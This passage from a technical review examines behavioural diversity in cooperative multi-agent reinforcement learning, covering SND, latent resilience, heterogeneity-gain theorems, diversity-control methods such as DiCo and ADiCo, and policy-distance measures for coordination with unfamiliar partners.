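The most striking result comes from a task in which the environment changed during training. Two simulated agents had to move north at 0.5 metres per second while staying 1 metre apart. After 100 rounds of training, a wind began to blow from the north. One agent, drawn as a triangle, could shield the other by flying in front of it, and the team earned more if the total wind on both agents was lower. Bettini and colleagues later removed the wind and brought it back, and repeated the whole sequence 11 times for each kind of team. The agents with separate policies developed as follows:

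| Training rounds | Wind | Reward | SND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | no | same as with a shared policy | 0.5 or less |
| 100–400 | yes | rises as the agents learn to shield | rises |
| 400–600 | no | same as with a shared policy | stays raised |
| from 600 | yes | at its maximum immediately | lower than in the first windy period |

The shared policy never learned to shield, because the agents could not observe which of them was the triangle. Between rounds 400 and 600 the two kinds of team earned the same reward, but only the team without a shared policy was ready for the wind to return. Bettini and colleagues call this readiness *latent resilience*. It showed in the raised SND but not in the reward.

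The agents kept the skill because flying in single file earned about as much reward in still air as flying side by side. If the formation had slowed them down, 200 rounds of training without wind might have erased it.

SND also didn't identify the skill. It showed only that the two policies still differed, and they would also have differed if one agent had picked up a harmless habit of drifting to the left. Anyone watching the formation would have seen the triangle in front, and a few test episodes with wind at round 500 would have shown whether the agents could still handle it. A raised SND is useful in practice because it can prompt such a test when nobody knows which skill to look for. Showing that SND predicts resilience would require a comparison team with an equally high SND but no experience of wind.

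The 2024 paper repeated the finding in a task called Dynamic Passage, with six training runs each for teams with separate policies and teams with a shared policy. Two linked robots of different sizes had to pass through two gaps, both initially wide enough for either robot. At round 100 one gap narrowed, and both kinds of team fell to a success rate of about 50%, as expected if they chose an arrangement at random. By round 700 the teams with separate policies had learned to send the larger robot to the larger gap. The narrow gap then widened, and both kinds of team succeeded again, but SND stayed high in the teams with separate policies. When the gap narrowed again at round 900, the performance of those teams did not change, while the teams with a shared policy dropped as before.

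The second task makes it less likely that the wind result was peculiar to flocking. In both cases, however, the agents had already trained for hundreds of rounds with the disturbance that later returned. The experiments therefore show that a team can retain what it has learned, not that it can cope with something new.

### Rules that converge while their wording does not

Reward can also level off while agents' behaviour continues to change. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* by translating policies into readable rules. Two simulated robots fetched shelves in a warehouse of 11 by 10 cells and received a reward of 1 for each requested shelf they delivered. At several points in training, a program searched for the shortest set of rules that reproduced each robot's recorded choices. One rule was to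 move forward when the robot was carrying nothing and a requested shelf was at most one cell to the north.

The paper compares two robots' rules in two ways, both based on the overlap between sets:

$$d=1-\frac{|X_1\cap X_2|}{|X_1\cup X_2|}$$

The sets for the *syntactic* distance contain the conditions under which each robot's rules call for a given action. The sets for the *semantic* distance contain the actions that the rules recommend in a given situation, and the distance is averaged over many situations. Suppose one robot's rule is to load a shelf at distance 0, and the other's is to load it at a distance of less than 1. If distances are whole numbers of cells, the rules always recommend the same thing, so their semantic distance is 0. Their syntactic distance is 1 because they have no condition in common. Comparing the wording of rules, like comparing the weights of networks, can therefore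 make policies that behave identically look different.

Over ten training runs, the semantic distance between the warehouse robots fell for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance did not fall noticeably. The distances also kept changing after the reward had levelled off, so an observer with only the reward curve would have thought learning was over.

The rules described the robots poorly, though, matching only about 8% of their actions early in training and almost 30% at the end. The fall in semantic distance may therefore partly reflect better rules. Inaccurate rules could have made the robots look different at first even if they had behaved alike from the start. Measuring the distance between the original policies on the same observations would avoid this problem.

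Veronese and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a game where two defenders keep an opponent away from a target. The opponent doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target, so the defenders benefit from covering both. The defenders shared a goal, but their rules remained almost as far from each other as from the opponent's, probably because each defender covered a different landmark. A shared goal made the warehouse robots more alike but not the defenders, and the reward curves did not show this difference.

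### How to recognise behavioural collapse

*Behavioural collapse* is a loss of differences between agents' policies during training. A low SND is not enough to diagnose it, because robots that share a destination ought to be alike, and a team may never have had any differences to lose. A falling SND isn't enough either, as the robots at the wall show.

It helps to track the whole distance matrix over time, not only its average. If four agents are all 1.5 apart and two of them become identical, SND drops only from 1.5 to 1.25, while the matrix entry for that pair drops from 1.5 to 0. Measurements don't need to be very frequent. *Graph-SND*, for example, records SND every 25 rounds in a run of 500. All the saved policies should be evaluated on the same fixed set of observations, including some from situations where the agents used to differ.

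Agents trained separately for the same job again show how large a distance can arise without any difference in roles. Suppose the distances between these agents range from 0.05 to 0.15. A pair of teammates whose distance has fallen from 1.4 to 0.1 is now no more different than two agents with the same job, while a pair at 0.6 still differs by more than the usual variation. The reference agents should not train together in a task that rewards dividing up the work, because they may then take on different roles. The two defenders had the same goal, but the distance between them is so large that using it as a reference would make almost any team appear to have collapsed.

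The team also needs several training runs. If its distances vanish in one run out of five, the cause may be an unlucky start. If they vanish in all five, the task, the reward or the training method is probably making the agents' policies converge.

No single threshold works for every team, because Wasserstein distance is in the units of the action. In Büchi and colleagues' system, which holds diversity at a chosen level, the success rate stayed stable over roughly two orders of magnitude of diversity, and the range of values that worked differed from task to task. A bounded measure such as total variation removes the problem with units, but it still depends on which situations are in the sample.

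One can test whether a suspected collapse in diversity matters by replacing one agent with a copy of the agent it most resembles and running the team again. If the return doesn't change, the remaining difference between the two doesn't matter for the current task. If the return was already poor, their similarity may be the reason, and one could check this by retraining the team with a required minimum of diversity.

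### Does a more varied team cope better with disturbances?

Bettini and colleagues present SND as a way to measure resilience that reward does not show. Their experiments are consistent with this idea, but the evidence has weaknesses. The same laboratory designed the measure and the tests. The noise, wind and passage experiments all used teams of two, and the number of training runs ranged from 3 to 11.

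The two kinds of team also differ in ways other than diversity. Two robots with separate networks have twice as many weights in total, each network learns from half as much data, and training one robot doesn't alter the other. Any of these differences could affect how a team responds to noise. A cleaner experiment would keep the network design fixed, train teams at several levels of SND, and expose them all to the same disturbances.

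A much larger independent study offers some help. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two abilities that researchers often confuse. *Robustness* is how well a team performs while a disturbance continues, and *resilience* is how well it recovers afterwards:

$$J_{\text{robust}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\ \Big|\ s_u\Big]$$

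Here *u* is a disturbance, *s*ᵤ is the state in which it leaves the team at time *t*ᵤ, *r* is the reward and γ is the discount factor. By these definitions, the payload experiment measured robustness, because the noise lasted for the whole episode. The wind experiment measured something else, because the agents kept training throughout.

Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks involving robotic hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They tried 34 training configurations with five runs each. They tested every result in 27 ways, once without disturbance and once each for robustness and resilience under 13 types of disturbance, for a total of 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 experiments. Overall, sharing weights reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience, but it helped when the agents were of the same kind.

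This is the best independent support for separate policies, but it supports SND only indirectly. The study varied weight sharing and measured reward, so it can't show whether teams with larger policy distances did better. Sharing weights also made teams perform worse before any disturbance, which may partly explain their poor performance afterwards. Li and colleagues found that teams that cooperated better were also more robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this connection weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

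The study also found that robustness is specific to the type of disturbance. Teams that withstood errors in their actions did not reliably withstand errors in their observations, and tolerance of small disturbances to every agent did not carry over to a large disturbance to one. A team that copes well with noisy sensors, such as the robots with the off-centre weight, may therefore cope badly when one of its members breaks down.

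### When an agent fails

Bettini and colleagues warn that specialisation can make a team fragile. If highly specialised agents can't exchange roles and have no backups, one fault may stop the team.

SND alone can't reveal this danger. The three example populations used earlier all have four agents and an SND of 1. Suppose two random agents fail. The all-different population always loses two behaviours. The one-outlier population loses a behaviour only if the outlier fails, which happens in three of the six possible cases. The two-pairs population loses a behaviour only if both agents in a pair fail, which happens in two of the six.

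Even this calculation assumes that the remaining agents behave as before when a teammate is removed. A striker might move into the goal after noticing that the goalkeeper is gone. Distances computed from ordinary rollouts can't detect this ability, because no agent is missing in those rollouts. Testing for it would require removing an agent, recording new rollouts, and checking whether a remaining agent now acts as the missing one did.

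*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of swarm deployments, concludes that mixed swarms are generally more resilient than uniform ones, though losing a specialised vehicle can remove an entire capability. Swarms in the reviewed work avoided this by reassigning roles or by having different vehicles with overlapping abilities. In an underground robotics contest, for example, four-legged robots with other sensors partly made up for the loss of flying scouts. Much of the variety in such swarms is in hardware, so the review is only loosely relevant to policy distances.

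Büchi and colleagues tested role reassignment directly. Their event-driven system gives the surviving agents new policies when a teammate is lost. In the football task, they removed a player at a random moment, and in the pressure-plate task, they removed the first agent to reach the second plate. Neither removal had occurred in training. The teams recovered and still did better than the competing methods did with complete teams, though those methods almost never completed either task. The experiment suggests that being able to change policy helps after losing a teammate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having diverse policies to choose from.

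Other recent studies improved fault tolerance without trying to make agents more diverse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained drones in teams of varying size, so a team that lost a drone mid-flight was left at a size already covered in training. This was enough to maintain performance after failures, even though training included none. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) instead trained agents with malfunctioning teammates. One component of the training system decides when an agent should malfunction, concentrating on moments when this would do the most damage, and another controls what the faulty agent does. The method improved final performance by up to 117% in StarCraft battles and 45% in a foraging game, without any change to the agents' networks.

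Depending less on teammates can help too. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several drones carried one load on cables, and one failed in flight. The remaining drones compensated for the loss when their policy ignored their neighbours' states, but the team began to swing violently when the policy took those states into account. According to the paper, a failure can't spread from drone to drone if their policy doesn't react to neighbours. Bettini and colleagues' robots at the wall relied on communicating their positions and velocities to each other, which might make them more vulnerable to this kind of failure.

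The simplest way to find irreplaceable agents is to remove each one in turn and record how much the return falls. Comparing these drops with the distance matrix can then show each agent's role. If an agent is far from all the others and removing it sharply lowers the return, it is a specialist that no other agent can replace. If removing it does not lower the return, its behaviour is unusual but unimportant for the task. Removing an agent that has an exact duplicate can also lower the return sharply, since some jobs need two agents.

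*PublicAgent* (2025) carried out such removals in a team of language-model agents, each with a different job, that answers questions about public data. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the team often produced nothing usable, with between 243 and 280 complete failures. The team could still answer without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, but its answers were less detailed or less coherent.

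## When does a team need agents that behave differently?

Removing agents one at a time shows which of them a trained team relies on, but not whether a team of identical agents could have done the job. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, show that the answer sometimes follows from the reward alone. Their theory covers teams that divide effort among tasks. Each of *N* agents has one unit of effort to spread over *M* tasks, and $r_{ij}$ is the amount that agent *i* gives to task *j*. An *inner rule* *T* turns the efforts on a task into a score, and an *outer rule* *U* combines the scores into the team's reward:

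$$R=U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\ \dots,\ T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

Agents are interchangeable, and so are tasks, and extra effort never lowers the reward. The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward agents can get when they may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward they can get when they must all divide it the same way.

Suppose two robots have to search two buildings. If one robot can search a building alone, the building's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts there, so the inner rule is the maximum. If the mission is only as good as its worst-searched building, the outer rule is the minimum. Specialists take one building each, so both buildings score 1 and the team earns 1. Identical robots that each put effort *c* into one building and 1 − *c* into the other earn the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*, which is at most 0.5. Specialists therefore earn 0.5 more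 than the best identical pair.

The gain disappears if a building's score is the mean of the two efforts. Specialists then give each building (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and identical robots that split their time evenly also give each building 0.5. This assumes that robots can split their effort. If each must choose one building, identical robots leave the other unsearched and earn 0, while specialists still earn 0.5. The table gives the gains for two robots and two buildings, first with divisible effort and then with all-or-nothing effort:

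| | Inner rule: minimum | Inner rule: mean | Inner rule: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer rule: minimum | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| Outer rule: mean | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Outer rule: maximum | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For larger teams with divisible effort, the two positive gains become (*M* − 1)/*M*. Amir and colleagues state this formula without a condition on team size, but it holds only when there are at least as many agents as tasks. Two robots have only two units of effort, so they can't fully search three buildings.

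### Three theorems about unequal effort

The general theory depends on how a score changes when the total effort on a task stays the same but agents contribute less equally, for example when efforts of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.7 and 0.3, or 1 and 0. Formally, one list of efforts is less equal than another with the same total if its *k* largest entries add up to at least as much, for every *k*. A rule is *Schur-convex* if greater inequality never lowers its result and *Schur-concave* if greater inequality never raises it. It is strictly Schur-convex or strictly Schur-concave if greater inequality always changes the result. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both because it depends only on the total. If a rule applies a function to each effort and adds up the results, a convex function such as the square makes the rule Schur-convex, and a concave function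 such as the square root makes it Schur-concave.

Amir and colleagues prove three theorems for teams with divisible effort and at least two agents and two tasks:

1. If every inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the outer rule strictly increases with each task's score, the gain is positive, except possibly when the best identical agents must all put their whole effort into the same task.
2. If every inner rule is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.
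3. If the outer rule is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, provided that task scores are never negative, are zero without effort, and add up to the same total however the agents divide their effort.

The proof of the first theorem rearranges effort without changing any task's total. Suppose ten identical robots each put 0.75 of their effort into one building and 0.25 into another, for totals of 7.5 and 2.5. Seven robots could instead work only on the first building and two only on the second, with the tenth splitting its time evenly. The totals stay the same but the contributions become less equal, which raises both scores and therefore the reward.

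The second proof reverses this step. If every member of a specialised team adopts the team's average division of effort, each task's total stays the same and the agents' contributions to it become equal. This can't lower a Schur-concave score, so identical agents do at least as well. Under the conditions of the third theorem, the reward is highest when one task has the entire fixed total. Identical agents can achieve this by all choosing that task.

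The exception in the first theorem matters. Suppose a building's score is the sum of the squared efforts, and the team's reward is the sum of the scores. Two specialists, each searching a different building, earn 1 + 1 = 2, but two robots that both search the same building also earn 2, so specializing gains nothing. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, specialists still earn 2 and identical robots earn at most √2, about 1.41.

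The first theorem doesn't cover the original example either, because the minimum of two scores isn't strictly increasing in each one. The minimum doesn't rise when only the larger score does. The gain of 0.5 comes from the direct calculation. "Convex inside, concave outside" is a useful rule of thumb for when specialists have an advantage, but the theorems don't quite establish it.

Amir and colleagues apply the analysis to two well-known games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, commanders spread troops over battlefields and win wherever their combined force exceeds the enemy's. Only the total on each battlefield counts, so identical commanders do as well as any others. In level-based foraging, agents collect food by standing next to it, and some items need several agents at once. If every item needs only one agent, a team that spreads out can collect one item per agent each step, while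 a team whose members all choose the same item collects only one in total.

### Does the theory predict what agents learn?

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network. They measured the gain as the reward with separate networks minus the reward with a shared network. The simplest test was a one-step game with four agents and four tasks. When each agent had to choose one task, the measured gains matched the predictions exactly. When agents could divide their effort among tasks, the two largest gains were 0.69 and 0.72, slightly below the predicted 0.75.

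They then used the same rules in three simulated games. In *goal capture*, two agents move towards two goals, and effort depends continuously on how close each agent is to each goal. In *tag*, two agents chase two others, and a chaser's effort is 1 for an escapee it has caught and 0 otherwise. In the *football* drill, one learner should deal with the ball while the other blocks an opponent. The average gains, over nine training runs each for goal capture and tag and six for football, were:

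| Outer rule, inner rule | Goal capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Mean, maximum | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Minimum, mean | 0.01 | 1.68 | not tested |
| Mean, mean | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Minimum, minimum | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Only values in the same column are comparable, because the games have different reward scales. The third row is the most convincing. The theory predicts no gain for goal capture, where effort is continuous, but a gain for tag, where it is all-or-nothing. The gain of 0.36 in tag is weak evidence, because the standard deviation between runs was 1.44. The football result is encouraging because the theory described only part of the reward, which also included terms for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it.

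Letting agents behave differently can lower a team's reward in practice, even though agents that are free to differ could in theory act alike and do at least as well as identical ones. In one test with eight agents and eight tasks, the team received a reward only if every agent chose the same task. Separate networks earned 0.75 less on average than a shared network because they needed more training to agree on a task. A predicted gain of zero from different behavior is therefore a reason to share weights.

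#### Different efforts do not require different policies

The theory compares how agents divide their effort, not the distance between their policies. This distinction matters when agents share a network but receive different observations. Amir and colleagues gave the agents in goal capture a sensor that detected nearby teammates, then gradually increased its range. The gain shrank towards zero as agents with a shared network learned to detect each other and pursue different goals.

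Such a team divides up the work even though its policy distance is zero, like the robots that used relative position to decide who gives way in a corridor. A positive theoretical gain therefore means the agents should do different things. Whether they also need different policies depends on whether their observations let them work out who should do what.

#### Searching for environments that reward diversity

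Amir and colleagues also developed *Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search* (HetGPS), an algorithm that adjusts an environment to maximize the advantage of separate networks over a shared one. It runs a team of each kind in the same environment and measures the difference in their returns. It then calculates how small changes to the environment's adjustable parameters would affect that difference, and adjusts them to increase it. Both teams continue training as the environment changes. Adjusting the parameters in the opposite direction would find environments where a shared network is enough.

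In goal capture, the adjustable numbers controlled the inner and outer rules. Each rule was a weighted average that could shift smoothly from the minimum to the mean to the maximum. When both rules started at the mean, HetGPS moved the inner rule towards the maximum and the outer rule towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. It did the same in three runs that started from the opposite configuration.

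This shows that the search works, but it adjusted only two numbers, and the answer was already known from the theory. Varying walls, speeds or starting positions would be more informative, because the theory doesn't explain how the environment's physics affects the value of diversity. The method also needs a simulator that is differentiable with respect to these features. Amir and colleagues suggest alternatives for other simulators but did not test them.

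### Setting the amount of diversity

Even if a task rewards specialists, the theory doesn't say how far apart their policies should be. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to find out by experiment. Their method, *Diversity Control* (DiCo), trains a team while holding its average policy distance, SND, at a chosen target. It works as follows:

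1. A shared network proposes an action for the current observation, and a separate network for each agent proposes a deviation from it.
2. On a batch of observations from training, the method calculates the SND of the deviations alone.
3. It divides the target by this value and multiplies every deviation by the result.
4. It adds each agent's rescaled deviation to the shared proposal.

In symbols, agent *i*'s policy is

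$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

where $\pi_h$ is the shared part, $\pi_{h,i}$ the individual deviation, $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ the target, and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ the measured diversity of the deviations. Suppose the shared network proposes a speed of 3 and two robots' deviations are 0.2 and −0.2. The deviations are 0.4 apart, so a target of 1 multiplies them by 2.5. The robots then drive at 3.5 and 2.5, exactly 1 apart.

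This works because the shared part cancels when one policy is subtracted from another, and because scaling the deviations scales every Wasserstein distance between them by the same factor. Other measures need to scale in the same way, and HSE, which adds up the entropy of clusters, does. Bettini and colleagues also list the determinant of the distance matrix, but doubling all distances among four agents multiplies it by 16, so one would have to take its fourth root first.

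The guarantee has some practical limits. DiCo requires continuous actions, and it smooths $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ over successive batches, so diversity fluctuates around the target. The scaling factor is also fixed after training, so SND may differ from the target if the team meets new situations. SND can also overstate how differently robots behave when they can't carry out the actions their networks output. If two robots have a top speed of 1 and their networks output speeds of 5 and 9, the outputs differ by 4 but both robots move at speed 1. Bettini and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for outputs outside the permitted range.

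DiCo sets only the average distance between policies, so the agents still learn where to differ. In a navigation task with two robots and two goals, robots with a target distance of zero settled at the midpoint between the goals. With higher target distances, their policies differed most between the goals, where the robots had to go in opposite directions, and little where both goals lay in the same direction. Robots without a target distance sometimes differed where it served no purpose.

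#### How a target can be too low or too high

A steering task shows how to derive a target when the best actions are known. Suppose four robots each choose a steering command, and the best result comes from two robots choosing −1 and two choosing 1. Four of the six pairs are then 2 apart and the other two pairs are identical, so

$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{4\times2+2\times0}{6}\approx1.33$$

With a target of 0.5, the two groups can be only 0.75 apart. If they stay evenly spaced around zero, they steer at −0.375 and 0.375, and every robot is 0.625 from its best command. With a target of 2, the groups must be 3 apart and would steer at −1.5 and 1.5, so every robot overshoots by 0.5. The reward would be lower in both cases if it depends on accurate steering.

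If commands must lie between −1 and 1, 1.33 is also the largest SND that four robots can have, while two robots can reach 2. Bettini and colleagues chose SND partly so that a target need not change with team size, but this works only if all agents can be equally far apart. That isn't possible for four robots that steer along a single line, so they may be unable to reach a target that suits two.

### What happens when teams train with a target

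Diversity can help agents discover cooperation when rewards are rare. In a foraging task called Dispersion, four agents started together at the centre of an area with food scattered around them, and the team received a reward only when an agent ate something. Agents with a diversity target of zero moved as a group from one item to the next, because they all saw the same thing and had to respond in the same way. Agents without a target learned to split up, but two of them sometimes still pursued the same item at the end of training. Agents with a target of 6 learned the best strategy, in which each agent pursued a different item, and did so faster.

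In a game of tag with two chasers and one evader, chasers trained without a target SND ended with an SND of about 0.3. They earned little more reward than identical chasers, because both kinds of team simply ran after the evader. Setting a target of 0.3 made no difference to the reward, but a target of 0.6 almost doubled it. The chasers learned to cut off the evader's escape and trap it between them. The method was the same at both targets, so the improvement came from the higher target, not from combining a shared network with separate ones.

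More diversity does not always help a football team. In a two-a-side game where players moved the ball by touching it, a diversity target of 0.2 did better than 0.1 or 0.5. When players could also kick, which gave them more ways to differ, Bettini and colleagues found that teams with a target of 0.75 recovered fastest after strong opponents joined the game. The successful teams learned to pass. One player might run straight to the opponents' goal while its teammate dribbled past a defender and crossed the ball.

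In five-a-side games without kicking, teams with a suitable diversity target scored in almost every match against a scripted opponent. On a scale where 1 means always scoring and −1 means always conceding, they averaged about 1, while teams of identical players averaged 0.75. In the version with kicking, teams without a target became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. The best team with a target of 0.2 also played 10,000 matches against the best team of identical players and won 50.6% of them. Matches without a goal counted as draws, so the identical players won less than the remaining 49.4%. The large number of matches makes this comparison precise, but only for these two teams.

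The football experiments used three training runs for each setting and compared the best of several targets with a single alternative. This favours DiCo, because one of several noisy results is likely to be high by luck. Fresh runs at the chosen target would remove this advantage. The approach still improves on comparing separate networks with a shared one, because it varies the amount of diversity directly.

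### Adjusting the target during training

Trying several targets requires a full training run for each. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust DiCo's target during a single run. Their method, ADiCo, repeatedly moves the target slightly up and down and checks whether the team's return moves with it. At cycle *k*, it trains and tests the team with the target

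$$\theta_k=\hat\theta_k+a\sin\phi_k,\qquad\text{then sets}\qquad \hat\theta_{k+1}=\hat\theta_k+\eta\,\hat\xi_k$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the current best guess, *a* is the size of the up-and-down movement, $\phi_k$ is its phase, and η sets how fast the guess is adjusted. The signal $\hat\xi_k$ is positive if returns have tended to rise when the target rose and negative if they have tended to fall. Engineers call this method *extremum-seeking control*, and it works without a formula for how diversity affects reward.

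Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo with three robots on two tasks, using five runs for each setting. In navigation, SND settled at 1.2 to 1.3 when the robots had three different goals, at about 0.8 when they had two, and near 0 when they had one. These values fit the pattern from the earlier navigation tests. With two goals, two of the three pairs of robots need to differ, and two thirds of the three-goal value is 0.80 to 0.87.

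ADiCo's rewards were similar to those from the best of nine fixed targets, each of which needed its own training run of the same length. With three goals, the robots also finished episodes faster with ADiCo than with the best fixed target, 1.0. The nine fixed targets included 1.3, so this probably wasn't just because ADiCo found a better constant. Changing the target as the robots learned may have helped. When Patel and Jerath froze the target partway through training, the robots took longer to reach three separate goals. Freezing stopped both the target's small movements and any further adjustment, so the loss of either could explain the slowdown.

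The method can settle on a target that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It may also attribute an improvement to the target when it came from ordinary learning. This risk is probably greater against opponents that also learn, since they can change the team's return at any time.

### Different amounts within and between groups

A single average can't specify which agents should differ. In a game with six chasers and two escapees, one might want two groups whose members act alike but whose policies differ from the other group's. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Diversity Control*, adapt DiCo for this purpose by replacing SND with a weighted sum:

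$$\mathrm{SND}_{\text{struct}}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{mean distance within groups}+\alpha\times\text{mean distance between groups}$$

The user chooses the groups, the weight α and one target for the whole sum. Meeting that target doesn't guarantee that the method reduces differences within groups or increases those between them, which is how Yang and colleagues describe its effect. Suppose there are two groups of two agents, α is 0.9 and the target is 0.3. Groups with identical members meet the target if they are 0.33 apart. But so do groups that each contain one agent with policy A and one with policy B, if these policies are 0.55 apart. The mean distance is then 0.55 within groups and 0.27 between them, so the weighted sum is again 0.3. These groups don't divide the labour between them. Separate targets for the two distances would rule this out.

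In games with five, six or seven chasers, the method raised the average reward by up to 47% compared with ordinary DiCo, whose chasers often all pursued the same escapee. In a variant where chasers had to wear down each escapee's shield, it shortened episodes by about 13%.

The comparison is not quite even, because both methods had a target of 0.3 but calculated diversity differently. For two groups of three identical agents, ordinary SND is 0.3 when the groups are 0.5 apart. With α at 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.3 when they are only 0.33 apart. Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary DiCo only at 0.3, although raising the target to 0.6 had almost doubled the reward in the smaller game of tag. Ordinary DiCo might have done much better with a target chosen for this task.

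### Letting the distance decide who shares a network

Hu and colleagues let the agents learn and use the measured distances between them to decide which should share weights, whereas the methods so far choose a distance and make the policies match it. Their algorithm, *multi-agent dynamic parameter sharing* (MADPS), periodically measures every pair of agents using MAPD, the distance based on learned summaries of their decisions. It merges parts of two agents' networks if their distance is below a threshold and separates parts if it is above twice that threshold. Changing only part of a network at a time makes an early merger less likely to trap agents in a poor strategy.

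Hu and colleagues compared MADPS with separate networks, a fully shared network, a shared network with identity numbers, and a method that fixes groups of agents before training. They used navigation tasks, in which coloured agents had to gather at matching landmarks, and four very difficult StarCraft battles. The fully shared network failed at every navigation task because agents of different colours trained it to go to different landmarks. Identity numbers helped, but the agents still didn't gather closely enough to earn a bonus, and they failed when the experimenters shuffled their observations. Separate networks did moderately well at navigation but learned slowly in one of the StarCraft battles, where agents could have benefited from each other's experience. MADPS outperformed the alternatives overall, using the same threshold in all the tasks.

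That last result is surprising, since the scale of MAPD depends on the network that calculates it. A useful check would be how much the results change with the threshold. Early similarity is also a risky reason to share weights, as with the footballers who all chase the ball. MADPS can separate the networks again, but only after the players have become different enough.

### When less diversity is better

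Some tasks are easier for agents that act alike. In Patel and Jerath's second task, three robots carried a platform while keeping a ball balanced on it. ADiCo kept their diversity low and did as well as DiCo with a target of zero. Robots with separate networks and no target became more diverse as training went on, even though the task didn't call for different behavior, while their reward fell. With the heaviest ball, their performance collapsed.

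Forcing agents to differ can be just as wasteful. When Bettini and colleagues set positive targets for robots that shared a single goal, the robots had to find different ways of doing the same thing. In another task, Reverse Transport, training improved when the target was below the diversity agents reached on their own.

SND also counts differences that don't matter for the task, so a training method that simply rewards high SND would also reward arbitrary differences, and might encourage agents to sacrifice some task reward to increase SND. DiCo avoids this by fixing the amount of diversity, so agents can increase their return only by using that diversity better. Büchi and colleagues prove a version of this for their event-driven system, under some assumptions about the network. The rescaling cancels the part of each learning step that would change the measured diversity and leaves the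 rest to improve the return.

An exact diversity target can be wrong, so a range is often safer. Bettini and colleagues suggest a variant of DiCo that rescales policies only when their diversity falls outside that range. A minimum suits a team that keeps converging on the same poor strategy, while a maximum suits one whose policies become more different without any benefit. If several targets earn the same reward, the lowest is probably the best starting point, unless tests with disturbances or missing teammates show that the extra diversity is useful.

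## Do policy distances predict cooperation with unfamiliar partners?

If one player always pulls lever 1 and another always pulls lever 2, the total variation distance between their policies is 1, the largest possible. They always fail in a game that rewards them only for pulling the same lever, but always succeed in one that rewards them for pulling any lever. The distance is 1 in both games because it is calculated from the players' action probabilities, without the reward.

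Policies can also be close and still incompatible. Two robots that have to meet at one of two exits will fail if they act alike for 99 steps and then turn opposite ways at the last fork, even though their policies are only 0.01 apart on average over the 100 steps.

| Policies | What the game rewards | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lever 1, always lever 2 | pulling the same lever | 1 | always fail |
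| Always lever 1, always lever 2 | pulling any lever | 1 | always succeed |
| Same route, opposite exits | reaching the same exit | 0.01 | always fail |
| Both always go at a doorway | exactly one going | 0 | always fail |

Distance is more informative when one partner replaces another. Suppose robot *a* works well with partner *i*, and the total variation distance between *i* and a substitute *j* is at most ε in every situation. Over an episode of *T* steps,

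$$|J(a,i)-J(a,j)|\le T\,\varepsilon\,G$$

where *J* is a pair's expected return and *G* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns. At each step, one can link the two partners' random choices so that they differ with probability at most ε, so the episodes differ at all with probability at most *T*ε. If ε is 0.0001 and the episode lasts 400 steps, changing partners alters the return by at most 4% of its range. If ε is 0.01, the bound is four times the whole range and therefore useless. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, prove a related result. They use it to argue that an agent that does well with every member of a pool will also do well with a person whose policy is close enough to one of them.

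The average distance between policies in a pool offers no such guarantee. Researchers have instead relied on the looser idea that agents trained with a more varied pool cooperate better with unfamiliar partners.

### Expected action variation

McKee and colleagues tested this idea with expected action variation (EAV). EAV is the average total variation distance over all pairs of agents in a population, measured on states pooled from every population under comparison. They estimated the action probabilities by sampling several actions from each agent in every state and counting how often each occurred.

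The published pseudocode seems to omit the factor of one half in total variation distance, which would let EAV reach 2. The paper gives a range of 0 to 1, so the omission is probably a slip in the write-up.

The paper's interpretation of EAV is a bigger problem. McKee and colleagues describe it as the probability that two randomly chosen agents will select different actions in the same state. This is correct only if agents never act at random. Two identical agents that each toss a fair coin between two actions disagree half the time, although the total variation distance between them is 0. The Hamming distance has the same problem. For robots A and B at the doorway, the probability of different actions is 0.83 and the total variation distance is 0.7. EAV cannot exceed the probability of disagreement, so an EAV of 0.5 means that two randomly chosen agents disagree at least half the time.

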